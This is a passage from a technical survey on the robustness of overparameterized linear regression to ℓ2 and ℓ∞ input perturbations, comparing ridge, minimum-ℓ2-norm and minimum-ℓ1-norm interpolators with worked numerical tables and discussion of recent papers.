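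Hao and Zhang's power-law example from the previous section, with eigenvalues i^−(1+1/√n) and noise variance n^(−1/4), shows the difference. The table gives both risks for n = 10,000 and α = 0.1.

| Penalty λ | Standard risk | Squared norm | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0019 | 13.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 5.4 | 0.079 |
| 0.032 | 0.0095 | 3.3 | 0.070 |
| 0.1 | 0.043 | 2.3 | 0.12 |
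| True parameter θ | 0 | 3.4 | 0.034 |

This time, even a small penalty reduces accuracy as it improves robustness. The signal extends far into the weak directions, so any extra shrinkage loses some of it, and tuning the penalty on clean data would set it to zero. A penalty of 0.032 cuts the adversarial risk by more than half but makes the standard risk five times as large.

The third row uses λ = n^(−3/8). At this rate the fitted noise adds roughly σ²√n/(nλ²) = 1 to the squared norm at every sample size. The lost signal is of order λ/log²(1/λ), which tends to zero. For the interpolator, with τ of about n^(−1/2), the corresponding loss is of order n^(−1/2)/log²n. The ratio of the two standard risks therefore grows like n^(1/8), as the theorem requires, although both risks tend to zero. With n = 1,000,000, the ridge estimator's standard risk is 0.00051, about eight times the interpolator's,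 and its adversarial risk is 0.045, compared with 0.36 for the interpolator. Both of the ridge estimator's risks fall from n = 10,000 to n = 1,000,000.

In this example, the condition holds only for very large n. With b = 2 and n = 10,000, the cross effective rank at k∗ is only about 160, and the condition requires about 1,400. The index w∗ doesn't drop below k∗ until n is somewhere between ten billion and a hundred billion. The penalty's downside is visible at much smaller n, but the theorem explains it only in the limit.

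A slowly shrinking penalty in fact works for every benign spectrum whose largest eigenvalue is fixed, provided ‖θ‖₂ and σ stay bounded. Benign overfitting then requires L²/n to tend to zero, where L², the mean squared input length, is also the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ. An eigenvalue s of XXᵀ contributes σ²s/(s + nλ)² to the squared length of the fitted noise, and this is at most σ²s/(nλ)². The eigenvalues add up to about nL², so the fitted noise has squared length at most about

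σ²L²/(nλ²).

The signal part of the estimator is never longer than θ. For the standard risk, the inequality λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ)² ≤ 1/(4τ) bounds the lost signal by τ‖θ‖₂²/4 and the noise term σ²D/n by σ²L²/(4nτ), apart from a factor that tends to 1. Since τ lies between λ and λ + L²/n, choosing λ = (L²/n)^(1/4) makes all of these terms tend to zero except the length of the signal part. The standard risk therefore tends to zero, and the adversarial risk is at most α²‖θ‖₂² in the limit, which is the adversarial risk of θ itself. The drawback is a slower rate of convergence, which can matter a good deal at realistic sample sizes.

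### Without label noise

A penalty can also remove error that doesn't come from fitting noise. The noise-free result of Donhauser and colleagues concerns isotropic Gaussian inputs and perturbations orthogonal to θ. Projecting θ onto the span of the training inputs gives the estimate a component orthogonal to θ. As the penalty grows, this orthogonal error falls faster than the error along θ rises. With five features per example, ‖θ‖₂ = 1 and α = 0.4, a penalty of about 5 lowers the adversarial risk under their definition from 1.05 to 0.98 and raises the standard risk from 0.80 to 0.86. The gain is modest, since predicting zero for every input has a risk of 1.

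### Trade-offs that remain with unlimited data

Several other results describe a conflict between accuracy and robustness, but most attribute it to the sensitivity of the true function, which more data would not remove. For linear regression with known θ and Σ, Xing and colleagues show that the best predictor under ℓ2 attacks on Gaussian inputs is (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σθ for some penalty λ that depends on the budget, so ridge shrinkage is the right remedy even without noise. In the flat-tail example, λ is zero up to a budget of about 0.80, so the true parameter minimizes both risks at α = 0.1. The whole conflict in the first table therefore comes from estimating that parameter with limited, noisy data.

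Javanmard and colleagues compute the full trade-off curve for isotropic Gaussian inputs by minimizing weighted sums of standard and adversarial risk. They measure both risks against the noisy label, so they find a conflict even at small budgets, where Xing and colleagues find none. For example, when σ and the length of θ are both 1 and α = 0.5, θ has a standard risk of 1 and an adversarial risk of 2.05. Shrinking it to 0.52θ lowers the adversarial risk to 1.76 but raises the standard risk to 1.23. The noise in their curve is in the test label, and no estimator has fitted it.

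Hao and Zhang distinguish this work from their own in a similar way. They write that the true parameter in this work is not robust, and that the estimators are mildly vulnerable because their norms stay comparable to the norm of the true parameter.

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, derives a bound for almost any prediction problem. If a predictor's output changes sharply near typical inputs, it cannot have low error both before and after an attack, because the two outputs cannot both be close to the same label. For a linear predictor b and a loss of half the squared error, the sum of the two risks is at least α²‖b‖∗²/6. Bahmani uses this to show that, under ℓ2 attacks, no linear predictor can keep its adversarial risk comparable to σ² once α is much larger than σ√λ₁/√(θᵀΣθ), unless the signal is weak relative to the noise.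 That threshold depends only on the true parameter and the data distribution. In the flat-tail example it is of order 1, so it gives no reason to expect high adversarial risk at α = 0.1. The inequality does reflect fitted noise when b is the interpolator, but applying it then requires computing the interpolator's norm.

In classification, the true decision boundary has the role that the true parameter's norm has in regression. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, show that the excess adversarial error equals, up to a factor of 2, the ordinary excess error plus the probability that an input lies within the attack's reach of a point with a different predicted label. In the worst case, part of this error remains even when the distribution is fully known, and it can shrink more slowly than the attack radius r, for example like r^(3/4). They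 also show that at some attack strengths, achieving the best ordinary rate forces a suboptimal adversarial rate. This result is closer to Hao and Zhang's theorem because both compare rates, but here the cause is the shape of the boundary instead of stored noise. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) shows that, with a flexible enough class of classifiers, robust training at attack size ε reduces geometric accuracy by at most order √ε.

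### Early stopping and adversarial training

Stopping gradient descent early can shrink the predictor in much the same way as a ridge penalty. Dohmatob and Scetbon show that when gradient descent starts from zero and has unlimited data, some stopping time always gives a predictor whose adversarial risk under ℓ2 attacks is at most about 1.69 times the lowest possible. Their proof matches stopping at time t with a ridge penalty proportional to 1/t.

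Adversarial training also leads to a ridge solution. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses stochastic gradient descent on attacked Gaussian inputs, with a fresh example at every step. When the process converges, its limit solves a ridge problem, and the training dynamics determine the penalty. Javanmard and colleagues study finite training sets and find that adversarial training at small to moderate budgets also lowers the standard risk when there are more features than examples, much as the ridge penalty did in the flat-tail example.

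All of this depends on the penalty and the attack both using the ℓ2 norm. Dohmatob and Scetbon give an example with two independent features of variance 1 and θ = (1/√m, 1), in which the attacker can change the first feature by up to α√m but the second by only α/√m. The best response is to drop the first weight, which contributes little to the prediction and is very easy to exploit. Gradient descent on these features shrinks both weights by the same factor, so wherever it stops, the ratio of its adversarial risk to the optimum grows without bound as m increases. For classifiers, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, likewise find that penalizing the dual norm of the attack can help a lot, and that the choice of penalty matters more as attacks get stronger.

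## Attacks that change every feature a little: the ℓ∞ case

An ℓ∞ attack can change every feature by up to α, which moves the prediction by up to α‖θ̂‖₁, where ‖θ̂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The minimum-norm interpolator has the smallest ℓ2 norm of any interpolator, but its ℓ1 norm can be anywhere from 1 to √p times its ℓ2 norm.

### The ℓ1 norm of a random direction

A vector of p independent standard Gaussian entries points in a uniformly random direction. The average absolute value of an entry is √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, so the ℓ1 norm is about 0.798p, while the ℓ2 norm is about √p. A random direction therefore has

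‖v‖₁ ≈ √(2p/π) · ‖v‖₂,

which is about 80 percent of the largest possible ratio, √p. There is very little variation around this value when p is large. With p = 10,000, the Gaussian vector's ℓ1 norm has a mean of 7,979 and a standard deviation of 60.

Changing every feature by α produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length α√p. The best ℓ2 attack of that length would move the prediction by α√p‖θ̂‖₂, and if θ̂ points in a random direction, the ℓ∞ attack achieves about 80 percent of this. In the squared error, the ℓ∞ attack term is 2/π, or about 64 percent, of the ℓ2 attack term. When the weights are spread over all features, most of the difference between the two attacks is therefore in the budget, because a fixed α allows the ℓ∞ attacker a longer perturbation with every added feature. This qualifies Ribeiro and Schön's suggestion that the two kinds of attack might behave fundamentally differently.

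### A conjecture about random projections

The estimator's direction is not completely random, because part of it is the projected signal Φθ. Ribeiro and Schön projected a fixed vector onto random n-dimensional subspaces, 100 times for each setting. Its ℓ2 norm shrank like √(n/p) as p grew, but its ℓ1 norm stayed near 0.8√n times the length of the original vector. They conjectured that

E‖Φθ‖₁ = c√n · ‖θ‖₂, with c ≈ 0.8,

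and proved that the ℓ1 norm stays close to its mean, whatever that mean is.

For p much larger than n, the constant follows from rotation invariance. Split Φθ into a part along θ and a part orthogonal to it. The first has length about (n/p)‖θ‖₂ and the second about √(n/p)‖θ‖₂, so the orthogonal part dominates. Rotating the inputs around θ does not change their distribution, so the orthogonal part is equally likely to point in any direction at right angles to θ. Its ℓ1 norm is therefore about

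√(2p/π) · √(n/p) · ‖θ‖₂ = √(2n/π) · ‖θ‖₂.

The part along θ adds at most (n/√p)‖θ‖₂, which is negligible in comparison. So the constant is c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, as long as n is also large enough to make the projected length predictable.

The conjecture cannot hold exactly for every n and p. At n = p the projection leaves θ unchanged, so the ℓ1 norm is that of θ itself and depends on the choice of θ. At p = 2n the constant is about 0.56 if θ has a single nonzero entry and 0.82 if all its entries are equal.

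An older theorem of Vitali Milman's, stated in *Random version of Dvoretzky's theorem in $\ell_p^n$* (Paouris, Valettas and Zinn, 2015), applies to the whole estimator. With high probability, every vector in a random subspace of dimension n up to a constant times ε²p has an ℓ1 norm within a factor of 1 ± ε of √(2p/π) times its ℓ2 norm. Isotropic Gaussian training inputs span such a subspace, and θ̂ always lies in it. The ratio therefore holds for signal and fitted noise together. Ribeiro and Schön's argument, which bounds the noise separately, needs the signal to be large relative to the noise.

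Szarek and Wolff (2024), in *Radii of Euclidean sections of $\ell_p$-balls*, prove that every subspace of large dimension contains a vector whose ratio is at most about √(2p/π). Arranging the inputs differently therefore could not make all the ratios much higher than they already are in a random subspace. They also show that every n-dimensional subspace contains a vector with a ratio of at least √n. In a subspace spanned by n of the feature axes, the largest ratio is exactly √n.

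### Equal variances: the attack term levels off

For isotropic features, the squared ℓ2 norm is r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1), where r is the length of θ. If θ points in a random direction, so does θ̂, and multiplying by 2p/π gives

‖θ̂‖₁² ≈ (2n/π) · (r² + σ²γ/(γ − 1)).

For a fixed θ, the formula holds when p is much larger than n. When p and n are closer, Han and Xu's comparison with a simpler Gaussian problem gives the corrections, because it also applies to ‖θ̂‖₁/√p.

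Adding features reduces the ℓ2 norm of the estimate but gives the attacker more weights to exploit. As p grows, these two effects cancel, and the attack term approaches (2n/π)(r² + σ²)α², which does not depend on the number of features.

With n = 100, r² = σ² = 1 and α = 0.1, the interpolator's squared ℓ1 norm is 191 at p = 200, 134 at p = 1,000 and 128 at p = 10,000, close to its limit of 127. From p = 200 to p = 10,000, the ℓ∞ adversarial risk falls from 6.1 to 4.1. The ℓ2 adversarial risk at the same α falls from 1.75 to 1.02, close to 1, the risk of predicting zero for every input. Adding more features would still leave the interpolator's ℓ∞ adversarial risk at about four times the risk of predicting zero.

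The interpolator's adversarial risk of 4.1 can be far above or far below that of the true parameter θ, depending on how θ's weight is spread across the features. If θ has a single nonzero entry, its adversarial risk is α²r² = 0.01, and the interpolator's is about 400 times as large. If θ points in a random direction, its squared ℓ1 norm is 2pr²/π, and at p = 10,000 its adversarial risk is about 64. The interpolator's risk is then much lower than θ's, mainly because the interpolator recovers only one percent of the signal.

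Correlation between features increases the ℓ1 norm. Ribeiro and Schön also consider features with variance 1 and pairwise correlation ρ. Nearly all directions then have variance 1 − ρ, and the noise part of the squared norm is multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.5 and the values above, the limit of ‖θ̂‖₁² is 191 instead of 127.

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* bounds the gap between the square roots of the adversarial and standard risks. For the minimum-norm interpolator under ℓ∞ attacks, this bound grows like √p, which the paper gives as the reason for the vulnerability. But an upper bound alone can't establish vulnerability. In the isotropic model, the gap is at most α‖θ̂‖₁, which levels off at about 1.13 in this example.

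### The flat tail: growth with every added feature

In the flat-tail model, one strong feature carries the signal and p weak features of variance T/p absorb the noise. The weak features here are the observed features themselves, so the coordinates run along the principal directions of the covariance. (The ℓ2 norm is the same in any orthogonal coordinate system, but the ℓ1 norm is not.)

Each tail weight is a sum over the training examples of the residual times the value of that weak feature, divided by T. The residuals have total squared length of about nσ², so the weight has variance

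(T/p) · nσ²/T² = nσ²/(pT).

Its average absolute value is √(2/π) times the square root of this. Adding up p such weights gives ‖θ̂_tail‖₁ ≈ √(2/π) · σ√(np/T), and the attack term is

α²‖θ̂‖₁² ≈ (2/π) · α²σ²np/T.

Splitting the same tail variance among more features improves ordinary predictions, because the standard risk contains the term nσ²/p, but it also makes the ℓ∞ attack stronger. The next table uses n = 100 and T = σ² = 1, with a budget of 0.1 for the ℓ2 attack and 0.001 for the ℓ∞ attack. The two perturbations have the same ℓ2 length at p = 10,000.

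| Weak features p | Standard risk | ℓ2 adversarial risk, α = 0.1 | ℓ∞ adversarial risk, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 1.26 | 0.84 |
| 100,000 | 0.011 | 1.18 | 6.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 1.17 | 64 |

The true parameter has one nonzero weight, so its ℓ∞ adversarial risk is 0.000001 in every row. Therefore, almost all of the damage in the last column comes from fitted noise.

The growth with p again depends on holding the attack budget α fixed. A weak feature has standard deviation √(T/p), which falls from 0.01 to 0.001 down the table, so the attack grows from a tenth of a standard deviation to a full one. If α is instead a fixed fraction c of that standard deviation, the attack term becomes (2/π)c²nσ², which does not depend on p or T. At c = 0.1, the adversarial risk stays between 0.77 and 0.84 in all three rows. The risk still grows with n, as it did for ℓ2 attacks proportional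 to input length.

For some infinite spectra, the interpolator's ℓ1 norm is infinite even though its ℓ2 norm is finite. In Hao and Zhang's power-law example, a tail weight has typical size proportional to the square root of its eigenvalue, and the sum of these square roots diverges. The same is true of the θ in their example, whose entries also decrease too slowly to have a finite sum. No linear predictor with such weights is robust to a change of fixed size in every coordinate, whether or not it has fitted any noise.

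### Two ways of scaling the inputs

Ribeiro and Schön consider dividing isotropic inputs by √p, which keeps their average length constant, or by √(log p), which keeps their average largest entry constant. Since dividing the inputs by a factor is equivalent to multiplying the budget by it, the attack terms for large p become:

| Inputs divided by | ℓ2 attack term | ℓ∞ attack term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α²(n/p)(r² + σ²) | α²(2n/π)(r² + σ²) |
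| √(log p) | α²(n log p/p)(r² + σ²) | α²(2n log p/π)(r² + σ²) |
| √p | α²n(r² + σ²) | α²(2np/π)(r² + σ²) |

The first scaling, to constant length, makes the level ℓ∞ curve grow linearly, while the ℓ2 curve levels off instead of falling towards the risk of predicting zero. Keeping the largest entry constant changes both curves much less. Ribeiro and Schön simulated the ℓ∞ case with n = 100, r² = σ² = 1 and α = 0.1, repeating each setting ten times, and their growth rates matched the predictions in the last column. Their upper bound uses the maximum ratio √p instead of √(2p/π), which makes its attack term about 1.57 times too large. This difference is hard to see on their logarithmic axes.

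For the same settings, the exact formula for Gaussian inputs gives the following adversarial risks. They are lower than the simulated risks because they are measured against the noise-free value, whereas the simulated risks include label noise.

| Inputs divided by | Attack | p = 200 | p = 1,000 | p = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √(log p) | ℓ2 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| √(log p) | ℓ∞ | 18 | 15 | 18 |
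| √p | ℓ2 | 7.9 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| √p | ℓ∞ | 422 | 1,404 | 13,000 |

The standard risk is the same under either scaling, falling from 1.5 to 1.0.

The high risk in the bottom row comes from a very large attack. At p = 10,000, dividing by √p leaves each feature with a standard deviation of 0.01, so α = 0.1 changes every feature by ten standard deviations. The largest of the 10,000 entries in a typical input is about 0.04. From about 1,200 features onwards, the change allowed to every feature exceeds that largest entry. This attack is not small by Dohmatob and Scetbon's test when both the input and the perturbation are measured in the ℓ∞ norm. With the largest entry held constant, α = 0.1 is about 8 percent of that entry at p = 10,000, and the adversarial risk hardly changes with p.

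Ribeiro and Schön describe the combination of an ℓ∞ attack with inputs of constant ℓ2 length as mismatched. They say that the most pathological results usually come from this combination, and that influential linear examples of adversarial vulnerability contain the same mismatch, often implicitly.

### Many weak features

One such example concerns a label that many features each reveal only faintly. Ribeiro and Schön adapted it from a classification problem by Tsipras and colleagues. The label y is standard Gaussian, and each feature is a noisy copy of it. The feature distribution as printed does not match the results they state, but these follow if, given y, each feature has mean y/√p and variance 1/p:

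xⱼ = (y + uⱼ)/√p, with independent standard Gaussian uⱼ.

The average squared length of an input is then 2 for every p. A predictor with all weights equal to 1/√p outputs y plus the average of the uⱼ, so its squared error against y is 1/p. Its ℓ1 norm is p · (1/√p) = √p. Ribeiro and Schön call this predictor optimal, but the exact optimum has these weights multiplied by p/(p + 1) and an error of 1/(p + 1). The difference is negligible when p is large.

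With 10,000 features, the error is 0.0001, the ℓ1 norm is 100, and each feature has a standard deviation of about 0.014. An attack with α = 0.001, about 7 percent of that standard deviation, moves the prediction by 0.1 and raises the squared error against y to about 0.012, more than a hundred times its original value. An attack with α = 0.01 moves the prediction by 1, which equals the standard deviation of the label.

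Overfitting does not cause this, because the predictor has not been fitted to any data. In the notation used so far, the true parameter is the optimal predictor, with entries √p/(p + 1), and the label noise has variance 1/(p + 1). A minimum-norm interpolator trained on 100 examples gives nearly the same result, because there is so little noise to fit. Its ℓ1 norm is about 99, slightly below that of the true parameter. In Ribeiro and Schön's simulation with a trained interpolator, the standard risk also falls and the ℓ∞ adversarial risk rises as p increases.

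The attack doesn't have to be an ℓ∞ attack either. Because the weights are all equal, the worst ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.1 changes every feature by 0.001, which is the same perturbation as in the ℓ∞ attack above. The risk grows with p because of how the budget is set. *Overparametrized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro, 2023) presents the example with features of mean y and variance 1, weights of 1/p and a budget proportional to √p. The ℓ1 norm is then 1 for every p, so only the budget grows. With a constant budget of 0.1, the attack would move the prediction by 0.1 for any number of features.

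### Several hidden factors

A more general model has d hidden factors, collected in a standard Gaussian vector z. The features and the label are

x = Wz + u and y = βᵀz + ξ,

where u is standard Gaussian noise in the features and ξ is label noise of variance σ_ξ². The columns of the p × d matrix W are orthogonal and have squared length p/d, so additional features bring more information about the same factors. Ribeiro and Schön show that this is a linear model in x with

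θ = Wβ/(1 + p/d), Σ = I + WWᵀ and σ² = σ_ξ² + ‖β‖₂²/(1 + p/d).

The second term in σ² comes from the uncertainty that remains about the factors once the features are known.

After division by √p, the covariance has d strong directions of variance about 1/d and a flat tail whose variances sum to about 1. This closely resembles the flat-tail model, except that each strong direction is spread across all the observed features instead of coinciding with one. The true parameter therefore has a large ℓ1 norm too.

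Ribeiro and Schön simulated this model with 20 factors, 200 training examples, σ_ξ² = 0.1 and α = 0.1, again ten times per setting. When they held the length of the inputs constant, the standard and ℓ2 adversarial risks kept falling as they added features and became lower than for any model with fewer features than examples, but the ℓ∞ adversarial risk grew linearly with the number of features. When they instead held the largest entry of the inputs constant, the ℓ∞ adversarial risk stayed roughly level.

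They do not report the length of β. Taking ‖β‖₂ = 1 and a randomly oriented W, the implicit-ridge formulas and the ratio √(2p/π) give these values for inputs of constant length:

| Features p | Standard risk | ℓ2 adversarial risk | ℓ∞ adversarial risk | ℓ∞ adversarial risk of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.17 | 1.42 | 189 | 46 |
| 2,000 | 0.031 | 0.61 | 517 | 250 |
| 20,000 | 0.020 | 0.52 | 4,670 | 2,540 |

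The adversarial risk of the true parameter θ also grows linearly, so much of the increase would occur even if θ were known exactly. At p = 20,000, the interpolator's squared ℓ2 norm is 36.6, of which 18.0 is projected signal and 18.6 is fitted noise. The squared ℓ2 norm of θ is 20.0. All these vectors have the same ratio of ℓ1 to ℓ2 norm, so fitted noise also accounts for about half of the ℓ∞ attack term, and the interpolator's adversarial risk is about 1.8 times that of θ.

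If the target moves with the input, the true parameter no longer contributes to the adversarial risk. The interpolator's adversarial risk is then still about 2,600 at p = 20,000, and it grows linearly with p. So overfitting alone is enough to produce the growth, although in this example the true parameter's sensitivity contributes about as much when the target is fixed.

The equal split results from the chosen values. For large p, the squared ℓ2 norm of θ is about d‖β‖₂², and fitted noise adds about σ_ξ²(n − d). If each of the 20 factors had a coefficient of 1, so that ‖β‖₂² = 20, fitted noise would make up about 5 percent of the attack term. With ‖β‖₂ = 1 and 2,000 training examples, fitted noise would contribute about ten times as much as the true parameter. Adding features increases both parts at the same rate, while adding training data mainly increases the part due to overfitting.

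Ribeiro and Schön find that, with inputs of constant length, the ℓ1 norm of the ridge estimator keeps growing with p, however large the fixed penalty is. This happens because the penalty can remove most of the fitted noise, but it only shrinks the signal by a constant factor and leaves it spread across all the features.

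## Fitting with the smallest ℓ1 norm against ℓ∞ attacks

An ℓ∞ attack exploits the ℓ1 norm of the weights, and neither the minimum-norm interpolator nor ridge regression keeps that norm small. An obvious alternative is the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. This minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator, also called basis pursuit, is the solution θ̃ of

minimize ‖b‖₁ subject to Xb = y.

Under an ℓ∞ attack, the attack term of a weight vector b is α²‖b‖₁². No exact fit has a smaller attack term than θ̃, because θ̃ is defined as an exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Another exact fit can still have a lower adversarial risk if its standard risk is low enough to compensate.

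In the toy case, the exact fits lie on the line 2a + b = 5. The fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm is (2.5, 0), which puts all the weight on the feature with the larger training value. Its ℓ1 norm is 2.5, compared with 3 for the minimum-ℓ2-norm fit (2, 1), so an ℓ∞ attack with α = 0.1 moves the prediction by 0.25 instead of 0.3. An ℓ2 attack of the same size also moves it by 0.25, slightly more than the 0.224 for (2, 1). With n training examples, θ̃ typically has n nonzero weights, regardless of the number of features.

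### The cost of fitting noise

We first assume that θ is zero, so the labels are pure noise, and that the features are isotropic and Gaussian. *Tight bounds for minimum ℓ1-norm interpolation of noisy data* (Wang, Donhauser and Yang, 2021) compares θ̃ with the solution of a simpler problem, which is built from p independent standard Gaussian values. The n largest in absolute value are each shrunk towards zero by t, the absolute value of the smallest of these n, and the rest are set to zero. The results, multiplied by about σ/√n, behave like the weights of θ̃. A standard Gaussian value exceeds t in absolute value with probability n/p, so t² ≈ 2 log(p/n) when p is much larger than n.

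The amount by which a Gaussian variable exceeds a high threshold t is roughly exponential with mean 1/t. The n nonzero weights therefore have an average size of about σ/(t√n), and adding them up gives

‖θ̃‖₁² ≈ σ²n/t² ≈ σ²n/(2 log(p/n)).

For the minimum-ℓ2-norm fit, the corresponding value was about (2/π)σ²n, which is (4/π) log(p/n) times the value for the minimum-ℓ1-norm fit, or 5.9 times at p/n = 100. Solving the simpler problem numerically, without the approximations for large p/n, lowers this factor to 5.2.

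Kur and Pathak (2026) obtain the same leading term geometrically in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*. The p columns of X and their negatives are the corners of a polytope in n-dimensional space, and ‖θ̃‖₁ is the factor by which this polytope must be scaled to reach the label vector. In the toy case, the polytope is the interval from −2 to 2, which must be scaled by 2.5 to reach the label 5.

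The next table gives numerical solutions for pure noise. The ℓ1 norms are squared and divided by nσ², and the standard risks are divided by σ².

| p/n | ℓ1 cost, minimum-ℓ1 fit | ℓ1 cost, minimum-ℓ2 fit | Standard risk, minimum-ℓ1 fit | Standard risk, minimum-ℓ2 fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.0010 |
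| 10,000 | 0.059 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.0001 |

The attack term of the minimum-ℓ1-norm fit still grows with the number of examples. With p/n = 100, σ = 1 and α = 0.1, it is 0.12 for n = 100 and 1.2 for n = 1,000.

If the noise is symmetric, any interpolator of labels that contain a signal has an average ℓ1 norm at least as large as the average of the smallest ℓ1 norm that fits the noise alone. To see this, let b₊ and b₋ be the interpolator's weights when the noise is ε and −ε, with the same inputs. Then (b₊ − b₋)/2 fits ε alone, so by the triangle inequality, the average of ‖b₊‖₁ and ‖b₋‖₁ is at least the smallest ℓ1 norm that can fit ε. Averaging over ε gives the bound, since ε and −ε have the same distribution.

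The attack term would stop growing only if log(p/n) increased in proportion to n. Wang and colleagues point out that the standard risk cannot vanish when p grows exponentially with n, because of known lower bounds for sparse problems.

### Standard risk and sparse signals

The same picture gives the standard risk for pure noise. The mean square of an exponential variable is twice its squared mean, so

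R = ‖θ̃‖₂² ≈ n · 2σ²/(t²n) ≈ σ²/log(p/n).

Wang and colleagues prove that this rate also holds when θ is not zero, provided θ has at most about n/(log(p/n))⁵ nonzero entries. The number of features must grow somewhat faster than n but much more slowly than an exponential of n. The theorem disproved an earlier conjecture that this interpolator's standard risk could not vanish when the noise is random. But the risk falls so slowly that halving it from its value at p/n = 100 requires about a hundred times as many features.

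On pure noise, the minimum-ℓ2-norm fit has a much lower standard risk than the minimum-ℓ1-norm fit, because it spreads the noise over all p weights instead of n. It is also much less vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks. For isotropic features and θ = 0, the squared ℓ2 norm equals the standard risk, so at p/n = 100 the ℓ2 attack term of the minimum-ℓ1-norm fit is about 23 times that of the minimum-ℓ2-norm fit.

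The minimum-ℓ1-norm fit has the advantage when there is a sparse signal to recover. It shrinks each large coefficient of θ by about σ√(2 log(p/n)/n), which tends to zero as n grows with p/n fixed, whereas the minimum-ℓ2-norm fit recovers only a fraction n/p of every coefficient. For the minimum-ℓ1-norm fit, the shrinkage times the ℓ1 norm of the fitted noise is about σ² for any n and p. The minimum-ℓ2-norm fit has the same tradeoff between the implicit ridge τ and the noise term σ²/τ, whose product is also σ².

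The same approximation, with the signal included, gives the following values for n = 100, p = 10,000, σ² = 1, α = 0.1 and a θ with a single nonzero entry of 1.

| Predictor | Standard risk | Squared ℓ1 norm | ℓ∞ adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-ℓ2-norm fit | 1.00 | 128 | 4.1 |
| Minimum-ℓ1-norm fit | 0.35 | 19 | 0.95 |
| True parameter θ | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Zero for every input | 1 | 0 | 1 |

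Switching to the ℓ1 norm lowers both the standard and the adversarial risk here, but the adversarial risk is still 95 times that of θ and only slightly below that of predicting zero. If the same signal is spread evenly over all 10,000 features, each coefficient is 0.01, far below the shrinkage of about 0.3. Nearly all of the signal then acts as extra noise in the minimum-ℓ1-norm fit, whose standard risk rises to about 1.4 and adversarial risk to about 2.6.

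In the flat-tail model, where the signal lies in one strong feature that both fits recover well, switching to the minimum-ℓ1-norm fit lowers the ℓ∞ adversarial risk but raises the standard risk. With n = 100, p = 10,000, T = σ² = 1 and α = 0.001, the adversarial risk falls from 0.84 to about 0.64, and the standard risk rises from 0.020 to about 0.24. With a million weak features, the adversarial risk falls from 64 to about 7.4, and the standard risk rises from 0.010 to about 0.12. The attack term still increases with p under the minimum-ℓ1-norm fit, but in proportion to p/log(p/n) instead of p.

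### Benign overfitting for other norms

The same question arises for every pair of dual norms ℓq and ℓq′, where 1/q + 1/q′ = 1. The interpolator with the smallest ℓq norm has the smallest attack term under ℓq′ attacks. Several papers from 2026 prove benign overfitting for such interpolators. Their theorems cover only standard risk, but the conditions also have a consequence for attacks.

Barzilai and Shamir study a few strong features that carry the signal and p weak features of equal variance v. Let κ be the average ℓq′ norm of the weak part of an input. They show that fitting a vector of residuals z with the weak features requires weights with an ℓq norm of about ‖z‖₂/κ. The weights that fit the noise therefore have an ℓq norm of about σ√n/κ. For q = 2, κ² is about the tail sum T, which gives the familiar squared norm of about nσ²/T.

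For a fixed number of strong features and any fixed q > 1, they prove benign overfitting when, up to logarithmic factors,

v · p^(2/q′) ≪ n ≪ p^(min(2/q′, 1)).

The left-hand side is of order κ². When n is much larger than κ², absorbing errors in the strong weights in the tail would add a lot to the norm, so the interpolator learns the signal. But nσ²/κ² then diverges for any fixed noise level. Wherever this theorem establishes benign overfitting with a fixed σ², the interpolator's attack term under ℓq′ attacks therefore tends to infinity for fixed α, while the true parameter's stays bounded. The interpolator's ℓ∞ attack term diverges too, because the ℓ1 norm is at least as large as the ℓq norm. This extends the conflict in Hao and Zhang's theorem to other norms, although the conditions used here are only sufficient and might not cover every case of benign overfitting.

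Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues obtain similar conditions for 1 < q < ∞ in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓq-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026), some of them for features with only a limited number of finite moments. They remark that the part of the estimator that absorbs noise naturally has a large ℓq norm. Their examples also show that the suitable spectra depend on q. For q between 1 and 2, their conditions allow power-law eigenvalues to fall no faster than about i^(−2(q−1)/q), which is 1/i for q = 2 and i^(−1/2) for q = 4/3.

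A value of q between 1 and 2 can be a good compromise. Adamczak and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Donhauser, Ruggeri and others for isotropic Gaussian features and a signal with one nonzero entry. With p = n² and q slightly above 1, the standard risk is close to σ²/n up to logarithmic factors, compared with σ²/log n for q = 1. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Bizeul, 2026) extends such bounds to independent, symmetric features with light tails.

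For pure noise at p/n = 100, the minimum-ℓ4/3-norm fit has a squared ℓ1 norm of about 0.29nσ², less than half that of the minimum-ℓ2-norm fit, and its standard risk is only 0.017σ². Keeping a signal is harder, since at p = 10,000 with v = 1, κ² is about 170 and 100 examples are therefore too few. The corresponding value for q = 1 is about 8.

When q = 1, whether overfitting is benign depends on the distribution of the features. Barzilai and Shamir construct an example in which every feature equals plus or minus a constant and the labels are pure noise with light tails. With more than 2n · 2ⁿ features, the standard risk of the minimum-ℓ1-norm fit is at least σ² log(n)/9 with probability at least 1/5. With so many features, every pattern of n signs is likely to appear among the columns of X. The ℓ1 norm needed to absorb the residuals in the tail is then proportional to the largest residual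 instead of to their Euclidean length. The fit therefore chooses the strong weight to reduce the largest residual, and a few extreme labels can distort it badly. Overfitting is benign for Gaussian features with the same covariance and dimension.

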